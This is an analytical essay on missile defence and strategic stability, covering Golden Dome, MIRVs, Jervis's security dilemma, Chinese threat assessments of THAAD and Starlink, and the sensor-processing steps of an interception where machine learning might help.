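# Unintended consequences of military technologies: missile defence, AI and strategic stability

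## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and missile defence in outline

Missile defence is the detection, tracking and destruction of missiles in flight. Some defences protect towns against rockets that carry a few kilograms of explosive. Others have the much harder job of stopping nuclear missiles fired from another continent. Like many military technologies, missile defence also has unintended consequences. A rival may build more missiles to get through a defence, or may begin to suspect that the country building it is preparing to attack. The stakes include nuclear war, and the issue is current again because the United States is building Golden Dome, a layered defence of the whole country. Much of the work inside such a system must be done within minutes, and artificial intelligence (AI) may take over a good deal of it from people.

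### Deterrence by retaliation

No country can today stop a large nuclear attack once the missiles are in the air. The main protection is deterrence, which means that an opponent holds back because an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. According to *Golden Dome* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, one of the major roles of American nuclear forces is to deter a nuclear attack on the homeland by threatening such retaliation, or a "second strike".

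The threat of retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments achieve this by making their weapons hard to find or destroy, for instance by putting them on submarines, in concrete silos or on trucks. North Korea, whose arsenal is small, carries its long-range missiles on road-mobile launchers. In 2023 it also tested a solid-fuelled missile, which crews can hide more easily and fire sooner than a liquid-fuelled one that must be fuelled before launch. Leaders and communication links must also survive the attack so that someone can order the second strike.

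Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than cities, undermines strategic stability. Its advocates usually justify it as damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear weapons can do, either by destroying them before launch or by intercepting them afterwards. Missile defence is therefore also a form of damage limitation, even if its owner's intentions are peaceful, and it works better with counterforce than alone. A defence that a full arsenal would overwhelm might be able to intercept the few missiles that survived a counterforce attack. A government that fears such an attack therefore has reason to count the attacker's missile defences as part of it.

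### Strategic stability

The Congressional Research Service defines strategic stability as "a state of relations between adversarial nuclear-armed states" in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear weapons. The lack of an incentive to strike first is called crisis stability (or, by some writers, first-strike stability), and the lack of an incentive to build up is called arms-race stability.

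Crisis stability concerns the hours and days of a confrontation in which two nuclear-armed states both think war is likely. If striking first would protect a state from most of the other's arsenal, waiting is dangerous, and each has to worry that the other has reached the same conclusion. If both can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains much by striking first, and both can safely wait. Arms-race stability exists when a state can leave its arsenal unchanged and still expect to be able to retaliate a decade later. The two can conflict. A state that doubts its second-strike capability can restore it by building more missiles, which may calm the next crisis but also gives its rival a reason to build more.

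The definition covers only incentives to use nuclear weapons or to build more of them. A relationship can therefore be unstable for decades without any fighting. Two states could also fight a conventional war and remain strategically stable, provided that neither came to see a reason to use its nuclear weapons or expand its arsenal.

American policy on missile defence has shifted with views on this subject. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible. They preferred to negotiate, to reduce Soviet incentives to strike first or to build more missiles to overcome an American defence. The result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to rely less on the threat of retaliation and more on interception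 from space. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and deployed defences that it described as limited, with North Korea and Iran in mind. Russian officials reject that description and see the defences as part of an open-ended effort to undermine Russia's ability to retaliate.

### The three phases of flight

Whether a defence could do that depends first on physics. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. It is called "ballistic" because its engines burn only at the start of the flight, after which the warhead coasts like a thrown stone. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, examined whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession. A missile on the 11,000-kilometre path from North Korea to Boston would arrive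 in about 40 minutes.

An interceptor is a weapon that destroys a missile or warhead in flight. Against an ICBM it is normally a rocket carrying a small "kill vehicle", which steers itself into the target. The table lists the phases of a missile's flight from North Korea to the continental United States and the American equipment for each.

| Phase | Duration | Sensors | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
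| Boost: engines burning | 3 to 5 minutes | Infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of the exhaust | None in service; space-based interceptors are under development |
| Midcourse: coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Radars and infrared sensors | Ground-based Midcourse Defense, in Alaska and California; possibly the Navy's Aegis system |
| Terminal: re-entering the atmosphere | Under a minute | Radars near the target | Possibly an upgraded THAAD, an Army system for shorter-range missiles |

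During the boost phase, a missile is easy to see and its warhead and any decoys have not yet separated, but it is hard to reach in time. An interceptor fired from land, sea or air typically has to start within about 500 kilometres of the point of interception, fly at 5 kilometres a second or more, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. It therefore cannot reach missiles launched from deep inside a large country. The time available also depends on the missile. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, but its newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170, a little under the usual range of burn times. Space-based interceptors in low orbit avoid the problem of distance, but each spends little of its time over any one launch site, so a defence needs a great many of them.

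The midcourse phase gives the defence far more time, but the defence must tell warheads from decoys and debris, a task called discrimination. Space has no air to slow objects down, so light and heavy ones follow the same path. Spent rocket stages, scraps of insulation, deliberately made fragments and lightweight decoys travel with the warhead in what engineers call a threat cloud. The physicists' study quotes a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need" for midcourse discrimination. Radars and infrared sensors are also vulnerable to high-altitude nuclear explosions, which an attacker might set off deliberately or a successful interception might cause by accident.

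In the terminal phase, which begins at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, air drag separates lightweight decoys from the warhead, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor has to be very fast and already close by to use that time. A terminal defence can therefore protect a metropolitan area or a command post, but protecting a whole country would require one at every place worth attacking.

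### Rockets against a city, nuclear missiles against a country

Missile defences have worked in war, most famously Israel's Iron Dome. The American Physical Society panel disagreed with the common view that this success puts a national shield against nuclear missiles within reach. It reasoned that long-range nuclear missiles are faster than the rockets Iron Dome intercepts, that they can carry decoys and, above all, that even one getting through would be catastrophic.

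Iron Dome was a response to home-made rockets, mortar bombs and artillery shells. The rockets fly 7 to 70 kilometres at about 1 kilometre a second and carry the explosive power of about 10 kilograms of TNT, whereas an ICBM warhead travels 10,000 kilometres or more at over 7 kilometres a second. Iron Dome also works inside the atmosphere, where lightweight decoys don't help the attacker. It reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, or 40 to 45 per cent of all those launched at the area it defends. Much of the gap is intentional, because the system doesn't engage rockets that will land in empty fields. There is far less room to let a nuclear warhead through. One with a yield of 10,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly that of the simpler North Korean bombs, is about a million times as powerful as the rockets.

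The Iranian attack on Israel of 13 April 2024 is a closer comparison because it included about 120 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. About half failed at launch or in flight. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count. The panel estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent. The defenders had advance warning and help from several other countries. The damage was minimal because most of the targets were air bases, which are hard to wreck with conventional explosives. Ten nuclear warheads on ten cities would have done far more damage.

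Stopping every warhead in a nuclear attack requires a very reliable defence. If a defence stops each warhead with probability *p* and its failures are independent, it stops all *n* warheads with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 90 per cent and ten warheads, that probability is about 35 per cent, so at least one warhead gets through roughly two times in three. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, the defence would need to stop each one about 99 per cent of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A decoy that works against the sensors once will probably work again, so a defence might perform very well or very badly in an actual attack.

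The panel concluded that no missile defence system yet developed has been effective against realistic ICBM threats, and that American capabilities would probably stay low for the next 15 years. It assessed only the threat from North Korea, leaving out Russia and China because their forces are larger and harder to stop.

A fair reply is that a defence need not be perfect to be worth having. One that let through 20 per cent of attacking warheads would still save eight targets out of ten on average. The Pentagon's 2022 Missile Defense Review set modest goals of this kind: to deny an aggressor the option of a small nuclear attack for coercion, to make an attacker less sure of success, and to reduce the damage if deterrence failed. The physicists acknowledged that people see such benefits in a limited defence but set them aside as beyond the scope of a technical study. Their work is therefore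 strong evidence against the idea of an impenetrable shield, but much weaker evidence on whether a leaky one would be useful.

### Golden Dome

For most of the past quarter-century, the United States said it wanted only a limited missile defence. A 1999 law confined the national system to defending against small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and against accidental or unauthorised launches by Russia or China. Congress removed the word "limited" in 2016, but under the 2022 Missile Defense Review the United States still relied on nuclear deterrence against Russian and Chinese ICBMs.

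President Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 went much further, calling for the design of a defence against every form of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). The peers and near-peers are Russia and China. The order led to the Golden Dome programme, which General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force runs.

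On 17 September 2026, Guetlein gave the first public account of how the Pentagon means to carry out the order. In the first of two stages, the programme is to link up existing equipment by 2028, with priority for defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation is a surprise attack on the leaders who would make the decisions in a war. In the second stage, it is to add newer technology by 2035, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and better sensors and communications. The first stage is much closer to the older, limited policy than to the order. Protecting leaders also helps to preserve the American second strike, and it threatens a rival less than a shield over American cities would. But the order still includes the aim of stopping attacks by peers, and Russian and Chinese planners have to consider the second stage as well as the first.

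Space-based interceptors are among the most disputed parts of the plan. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, some by moving data from sensors to interceptors and some by showing that their propulsion worked. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Contracts for a full constellation would follow only if Guetlein's office judged the idea feasible.

Money is the more immediate worry. Outside and official estimates of the total cost are far apart, and Congress has not settled even the current year's budget. In 2025 it approved nearly $25 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The programme has now committed all of that money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for another $17.5 billion,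 almost all of it through reconciliation again. The Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, indicated in September that this was unlikely. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead offered $9.4 billion through the regular budget, according to its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*.

The government has been running on a stopgap law that is due to expire on 11 December and includes no new money for Golden Dome. On 23 November the White House asked Congress to put $5 billion for the programme into the next stopgap, and warned that production could not otherwise continue (Smith, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, 2026). A week earlier Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, had said that the stopgap was not a concern for the programme. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Holmes was thinking only of contracts already signed. The U.S. House of Representatives'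 *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027 and so leave the regular defence budget unsettled into the new year.

Golden Dome has yet to intercept anything, and its first stage is more than a year away. But in May 2025, four months after the order, Russia and China declared that the United States was using it to undermine their ability to retaliate. The American Physical Society panel also noted that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, while its effects on rivals begin at once.

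## How weapons come to have effects their builders did not intend

A government usually buys a weapon for a particular job, such as stopping a North Korean missile. Its rivals plan less around that job than around what the weapon can do, or might do with some changes. Unwanted effects arise in at least five ways, and several of these can apply to a single weapon.

The simplest way a weapon can have unintended effects is by prompting a rival to build a counter to it. Facini and Stewart (2025) write in *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition* that President Vladimir Putin announced several new Russian weapons in 2018, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and justified them as ways to get past American missile defences.

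A weapon may also be able to do more than its stated job. Britain long needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out that such a navy was bound to threaten any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate, whatever Britain intended.

A rival often doesn't know what a weapon can do, so it plans against the worst the weapon might do. China objected to an American radar in South Korea because of what it might reveal about Chinese missiles, although the United States had sent the radar to help defend against North Korean ones.

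Some weapons are dangerous in combination with other systems. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi (2026), drawing on a series of expert webinars, report in *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* that space-based interceptors would have to fire almost as soon as sensors picked up a plausible threat, so they might hit a harmless space rocket or a test missile. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) warn in *Deterring or Spiralling?* of serious miscalculation if one state interferes with the satellites that another uses to watch for nuclear attack.

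Finally, protection can change how its owner behaves. Anti-aircraft missiles are defensive weapons, yet Jervis argued that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border against France, the countries of central Europe would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies". Egypt and Germany both welcomed this effect, but a government might also gradually take more risks once it is protected, without having planned to.

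### The security dilemma

Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. It can lead two countries to arm against each other even if both want only to keep what they have. Trust is of limited help, because a government that believes its rival is peaceful today cannot know who will control the rival's weapons in ten years.

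The strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether offensive weapons differ from defensive ones. If they differ, peaceful states can recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They also get some warning of aggression, since an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. The table shows the four combinations, with nuclear examples that follow Jervis's argument.

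| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states have reason to strike first. Example: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles | Each side's weapons worry the other, but both can be fairly safe. Example: well-protected missiles with one warhead each |
| Weapons for attack and defence look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay. Example: missile submarines, if navies became very good at hunting them | The safest case. Example: missile submarines that nobody can find |

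Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate, Salvador de Madariaga, thought this was hopeless because the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if the line between them was blurred. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. A fort can keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade, whereas heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army attacking forts. Many weapons fall in between. A short-range fighter, for example, can defend its own airfields or cover an advance.

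Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When both sides rely on the threat of retaliation, a missile that can only destroy cities is defensive, because using it first would be suicidal. Anything that might spare a state from retaliation is offensive, because a state that no longer feared retaliation would be freer to attack. This includes interceptors around its cities and warheads accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. Interceptors that protect only missile silos, however, help preserve a state's ability to retaliate, which is why some Cold War supporters of arms control opposed defending cities but favoured defending missile fields. Jervis thought that a Soviet attempt to regain a real defence would create a severe dilemma "even if not inspired by aggressive designs".

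This reasoning assumes that leaders regard a second-strike capability as enough. If they think a bigger arsenal impresses allies, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, they will want many of the same weapons an aggressor would. Jervis considered these beliefs mistaken and hoped American officials would say so, but many of them held the beliefs themselves. In a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long show that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations expected the nuclear balance to influence how the Soviet Union and America's own allies behaved. All three administrations supported weapons that could destroy Soviet silos.

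### Ten warheads on one missile

The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, did more than any other weapon to make this possible. A re-entry vehicle is a warhead in its heat shield. Earlier missiles with several warheads scattered them around a single target. On a MIRVed missile, a small manoeuvring stage called a bus releases the warheads one at a time, each on a path to its own target. The United States put three warheads on each Minuteman III missile in 1970 and up to 14 on each submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971.

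A common account is that the United States developed MIRVs to get through Soviet missile defences. A defence that could stop one warhead might fail against several, and a real warhead, unlike a decoy, is still a threat after the defence has identified it. Ruchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a secret history written at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, gives this as one of two main reasons, the other being that the list of Soviet targets kept growing.

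The case study *The Origin of MIRV* argues that American planners first wanted MIRV so that they could hit more targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that the original purpose was "to increase our targeting capability rather than to penetrate ABM defenses". Planners had found in 1961 and 1962 that they had more aim points than Minuteman missiles. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said that funding for MIRV had begun before the United States knew of Galosh, the Soviet defence around Moscow. Laird was then asking Congress to pay for an American missile defence, which gave him a reason to deny that defences provoke new offensive weapons. Even if the funding did come first, planners could have been responding to a defence they expected, because according to Ruchonnet they already assumed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was working on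 missile defences.

Both reasons probably mattered, to different people. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary when the Pentagon approved MIRVs in the mid-1960s, had capped the number of American missiles and was resisting demands from the military chiefs for more missiles and for a missile defence. MIRVs helped him resist both demands, because they covered more targets without more missiles and showed how cheaply an attacker could overwhelm a defence. The United States kept its MIRVs after the 1972 treaty limited missile defences and largely removed the need to get through them, so Soviet defences help to explain only why it first developed MIRVs.

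MIRVs did not threaten silos much at first. Splitting a payload makes each warhead weaker, and a silo is a small target under thick concrete. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads (each equal to 50,000 tonnes of TNT) with a single 10-megaton warhead, which has twenty times their combined yield. The ten would destroy ten times as many airfields but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

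Greater accuracy changed this. The distance at which an explosion can wreck a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving a warhead's miss distance improves its chance of destroying the silo as much as multiplying its yield by eight. Green and Long report that the radius within which half the warheads land, the standard measure of accuracy, fell from more than a nautical mile to under a hundred metres during the Cold War. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes calculations that even with a radius of an eighth of a mile, a 50-kiloton warhead had about a 62 per cent chance of destroying a silo of the kind the Soviet Union built in the early 1970s. Three warheads raised the chance to 95 per cent. By the same arithmetic, two give about 86 per cent, because the chance that both fail is 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.14.

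Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If its missiles carry one warhead each, it has to fire two missiles to threaten one of the enemy's, so it uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. If they carry ten, as the American MX missile of 1986 did, one missile threatens five enemy missiles. In general, a missile with *m* warheads threatens *m*/*k* silos if the attacker aims *k* warheads at each.

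Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles, all in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything can cover only 500 silos and has nothing left. With ten per missile, it can cover all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Its rival can do the same by firing first. Missiles with ten warheads are also tempting targets, since two warheads may destroy ten. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first that it did not have when missiles carried one warhead each.

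Even so, a first strike would not necessarily work. If 86 per cent of the 1,000 silos were destroyed, about 140 would survive, with missiles carrying some 1,400 warheads. A real attack could destroy fewer silos, because the explosion of one warhead can destroy the next to arrive. The Soviet Union also made its later silos much harder to destroy, and both countries had missiles at sea. MIRVs therefore did not put the whole second strike at risk, but the threat to land-based missiles was enough to make planners on both sides anxious.

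The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs on land in the mid-1970s. Its rockets were larger than the American ones, and the largest, the SS-18, carried eight to ten warheads, each several times as powerful as those on the original Minuteman III. The American lead had lasted about five years, and American silos were now in danger too. Negotiators had missed a chance to prevent this. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes a later account of the two sides' proposals by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. The United States proposed a ban on deployment that would have let it keep making and storing a weapon that only it had tested. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production, which nobody could have verified.

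In 2010 the Pentagon decided to go back to one warhead on each Minuteman III. Its stated reason, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, was to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first".

### Planning for the worst

In the late 1950s, American planners prepared for Soviet defences that they only assumed existed. More recently, Chinese planners have reacted similarly to two American systems, a radar and an internet service.

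In 2016, the United States and South Korea agreed to station a battery of THAAD, the US Army's defence against shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin imagined China retaliating against the United States with a missile launched from central China. THAAD's radar could track the missile early and pass its path to the US national missile defence, giving the interceptors more time and more attempts to hit it. The radar would also view the warhead from behind, and the reflection from that side might help distinguish it from decoys. This would be much harder with a radar ahead of the warhead.

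China had few missiles that could reach the United States at the time, so even a small improvement in American defences looked serious. A 2016 commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS argued that very few of these missiles, if any, would survive a surprise attack, and that a small but highly effective defence could stop the survivors. It suggested using THAAD's interceptors with a less powerful radar, with a range of about 500 kilometres.

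Technical analysis outside China has not supported the claim that the radar would weaken China's deterrent. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi describe the Chinese experts as sincere but mistaken. But outsiders have trouble establishing what the radar can do. Estimates of its range vary widely, partly because it has two modes of operation, according to The Strategist's *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees* (2017). The Obama administration offered to discuss the radar's technical limits with Beijing. China declined, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that THAAD was "certainly not a simple technology issue", according to The Diplomat (2017). Better data might have answered Li's argument about decoys, but could not have settled what a later American government might do with a radar in that position.

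Starlink is an internet service that runs on thousands of satellites in low orbit. The American company SpaceX built it mainly for paying customers. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi report that influential Chinese space experts simulated the United States using it to intercept hundreds of Chinese ICBMs. Two researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology similarly argue, in *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, that military versions with infrared sensors would let Starlink "track and intercept" such missiles.

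Most foreign experts dismissed the simulation. An infrared sensor can help find a missile but cannot destroy it. An interceptor has to reach a rising missile within a few minutes, and a Starlink satellite, whose engine is designed for adjusting its orbit, is too weakly powered to do that. There are also far too few Starlink satellites. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi cite an estimate that stopping just ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take 40,000 purpose-built interceptors in orbit, even if one interceptor were enough for each missile.

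China's wider worry about Starlink is better founded than the interceptor theory. Ukraine's army has used the network in war, and SpaceX has built missile-warning satellites for the Pentagon. Chinese scientists have published dozens of papers on ways to hunt and destroy Starlink satellites, according to an Associated Press review carried by Fortune (2025). RAND, an American research institute, lists a large Chinese satellite constellation among the responses under way. These programmes might well have gone ahead without the interceptor theory, so it's hard to say how much difference the mistake made.

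When capable engineers overestimate an enemy, the mistake is partly rational, because overestimating wastes money while underestimating may leave the country without a deterrent. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi add that Chinese experts tend to think too highly of American technology, and that tighter political control has left them less room to correct one another. Some in China have wondered whether Golden Dome is partly a trick to make China waste money on countermeasures.

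### Submarines and spy satellites

If every new weapon frightened rivals into building more, nuclear history would be one long acceleration. Some weapons have had the opposite effect.

Some military technologies protect a second strike without making a first strike easier. Hardened silos and early-warning systems do this, but missile submarines are the best example. An ICBM in a silo can destroy other ICBMs in silos, so each side has to watch how many the other builds. A submarine's missiles are of little use against submarines at sea, which are hard to find. Each side can therefore decide how many submarines it needs without counting the other's, and Jervis concluded that this removes the link between the two sides' forces that drives an arms race.

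Even submarines were only partly reassuring, because although they remained hard to find, their missiles became another threat to silos. Jervis noted in 1978 that these missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. But *The Origin of MIRV* shows that the Navy had planned attacks on such targets from the beginning, and the Trident II missile, which went to sea in 1990, was as accurate as the MX.

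Reconnaissance satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles, which left less room for worst-case guesses. A paper on Starlink by Chinese researchers cites the view that this openness made the Cold War arms race more stable. In the early 1960s the United States learned that the "missile gap", a Soviet lead it had expected, did not exist, and that it had about ten times the Soviet strength in long-range missiles and bombers. Yet it went on to build MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads to several targets. The satellite pictures that helped disprove the gap could also show planners where the silos were, and a longer list of known targets was one of the main arguments for more warheads.

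Both examples fit Jervis's theory better than they fit a general rule that weapons backfire. Submarines and satellites calmed the rivalry to the extent that they protected the ability to retaliate or reduced uncertainty, and they stopped calming it when they helped one side find and destroy the other's weapons.

### Unintended, or foreseen and accepted

People often call a weapon's effect unintended even though its builders predicted it or some of them wanted it. MIRVs are an example. Ruchonnet's history lists "the enhancement of a first-strike capability" among their advantages and says the issue was widely discussed at the time. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, which accompanied the history's release, highlights both passages. In November 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy's missile office to make hardened targets a goal for Poseidon.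 Only a few people in the programme were fully aware of the change, according to the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, quoted in *The Origin of MIRV*. The effect surprised many of the people building the missile, although their superiors had ordered it.

The danger to American silos is different because nobody in Washington wanted it. But it was predictable once the United States had deployed MIRVs and the two sides had failed to agree on a ban. Green and Long argue that successive administrations continued because they thought restraint would weaken American alliances and invite Soviet pressure. On that account, they thought avoiding those outcomes was worth the risk of a more intense arms race.

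Herbert York, a physicist who had directed Pentagon research, doubted that anyone had much choice about developing MIRVs. He argued in 1972 that so many separate programmes had contributed to them that stopping one would only have diverted the work to another. One contributor was a rocket stage for placing several satellites in different orbits. *The Origin of MIRV* replies that the Soviet Union had shown similar skill with its early Venus probes but did not build MIRVs at that time. It argues that technology provided the means to build the weapon but not the reasons, and notes that American officials had asked for it.

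The distinction affects what might help. If SpaceX's engineers never imagined that Chinese planners would see a communications satellite as an interceptor, explaining the satellite's limits could help. It would help less where a government has heard the objection and gone ahead, as the United States did with THAAD. Golden Dome is closer to THAAD, because Russia and China have already objected to it. The United States could not claim it had no warning if they build more missiles in response.

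## From detecting a launch to assigning an interceptor: the computing work and the place of AI

How much a rival has to fear from a missile defence depends largely on how well the system's computers turn faint and sometimes contradictory sensor measurements into a decision about which interceptor to fire at which object. Engineers automated much of this work decades ago, mostly with written rules and standard mathematics. Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules, could improve some of the steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

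The table follows one engagement, in which a ground-based interceptor tries to hit an ICBM's warhead in the midcourse phase.

| Step | Input | Output | Usual method | What machine learning could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellite images | An alarm, with a rough launch point and heading | Subtract the background and flag bright spots that move | Fewer false alarms; faster recognition of the missile type |
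| Tracking | Repeated measurements of an object | Its position and velocity, with a margin of error | Kalman filter | Better prediction of missiles that are accelerating or turning |
| Data fusion | Measurements and tracks from many sensors | One shared list of objects | Match what belongs together, then average by reliability | Better matching in crowded scenes |
| Discrimination | Radar and infrared features of each object | The probability that it is a warhead | Compare the features with physical models and earlier flights | Use of patterns too subtle for written rules |
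| Weapon assignment | Targets, interceptors and the odds of a hit | A firing plan | Optimisation, often approximate | Good plans in less time |
| Guidance | The target's track and the interceptor's own sensor | Steering commands | Proportional navigation | A better choice of target in the last seconds |
| Kill assessment | Flashes, debris and radar returns after impact | The probability that the target is destroyed | Compare with the expected signs of a hit | Better reading of ambiguous signs |

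In practice, the steps do not follow a strict order. Tracking continues throughout, for example, and data from the interceptor's own sensor can reverse an earlier judgement about which object is the warhead.

### Detection and tracking

Infrared satellites can spot a rocket's exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away. Some sensors work at wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs, so they don't see most fires on the ground but can see a rocket once it has climbed above the thickest air. Software subtracts the normal background from each image, flags spots brighter than a set threshold and checks whether they move as a rocket would. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. One satellite can measure only the direction to a launch, so a second satellite in a different place is needed to fix its position.

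Machine learning suits this step because there are many examples to train on. Rockets put satellites into orbit more than 200 times a year, and missile-warning sensors can record those launches. Engineers could use the recordings to build a model that distinguishes rockets from sunlight glinting off clouds, or one that estimates a missile's type from how its brightness changes as each stage burns.

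The first sightings are too rough to aim an interceptor with, so the defence builds a track, a running estimate of the object's position and speed. The usual method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter predicts where the object should be now from its last estimated position and speed and the pull of gravity. When a new measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it, and moves it further when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement.

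Suppose the filter predicts that a warhead is 1,000 kilometres from a radar, with a typical error of 2 kilometres. The radar then measures 1,003 kilometres, with a typical error of 1 kilometre. The squared errors are 4 and 1, so the measurement gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 3, or 1,002.4 kilometres. Its squared error is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, so its typical error is about 0.9 kilometres, smaller than the error of either the prediction or the measurement. If the warhead is approaching at 7 kilometres a second, the prediction for one second later is 995.4 kilometres, with a slightly larger error because the speed is uncertain too. The filter then repeats these steps with the next measurement. A real filter does the same for position and velocity in three dimensions.

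Objects coasting through space are easy to predict, because gravity is almost the only force acting on them. A missile under power is harder to predict, because defenders don't know when its engines will stop or which way it will turn. Engineers often run several tracking filters at once, each assuming a different kind of motion, and give most weight to the one whose predictions have been best. A neural network trained on many flights might anticipate turns better, but a warhead designed to manoeuvre can do so in ways that no recorded flight has shown.

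A Kalman filter also relies on engineers' estimates of measurement error, and a nuclear explosion in space could make those estimates badly wrong. The American Physical Society panel describes Pentagon research from 1963 on radar signals passing through ionised gas. The gas was ten to a hundred times thinner than a nuclear explosion would produce, and the cloud was much smaller, but it still caused tracking errors averaging 4 kilometres in radars operating at the frequency of American early-warning radars. A filter still set for errors of 1 kilometre would follow the bad measurements off course while its calculated uncertainty stayed small. Engineers can make the filter raise its assumed errors when measurements stray too far from predictions, but the track then becomes too imprecise to aim an interceptor.

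### Combining the sensors

No single sensor can follow a missile from launch to impact, and each type measures some things better than others. A radar measures distance well but direction less accurately. If its direction is off by a thousandth of a radian, it will misplace an object 1,000 kilometres away by a kilometre sideways. An infrared telescope that measures direction a hundred times more precisely would cut that error to 10 metres, but it can't measure distance on its own. Together, the two can locate the object accurately in three dimensions.

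Before combining measurements, the software has to determine which of them come from the same object. If it averages measurements of two different objects, it creates a track of something that isn't there. It usually rules out implausible matches, then chooses the set of matches with the smallest total disagreement. Ten radar echoes and ten existing tracks can pair up in about 3.6 million ways, but an algorithm from the 1950s finds the best set without trying them all. Matching across several sensors or several moments at once is much harder. In those cases, the software may keep several possible sets of matches until later measurements show which is correct.

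Small faults in timing and combining sensor data can spoil tracking. If two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, their position readings for a warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second will be 700 metres apart. People still do some of the clock checking by hand. According to ExecutiveGov, Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the US Army's missile and space programmes, wanted to reduce the need for people to verify that timing data matched the satellites' time. Another common fault is counting the same evidence twice. If two command posts both base their tracks on one radar, averaging the tracks as if they were independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

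### Telling warheads from decoys

By this stage the defence may have accurate tracks of a hundred objects without knowing which are warheads. A warhead is only about a metre long and can easily be mistaken for other objects in the threat cloud on radar and infrared sensors. Discrimination software therefore looks for physical differences. A heavy warhead and a thin balloon cool at different rates in the Earth's shadow, and they wobble differently as they spin, which makes their radar echoes flicker in different patterns. The software compares these features with predictions based on physics or data from earlier flights, and gives each object a probability of being a warhead.

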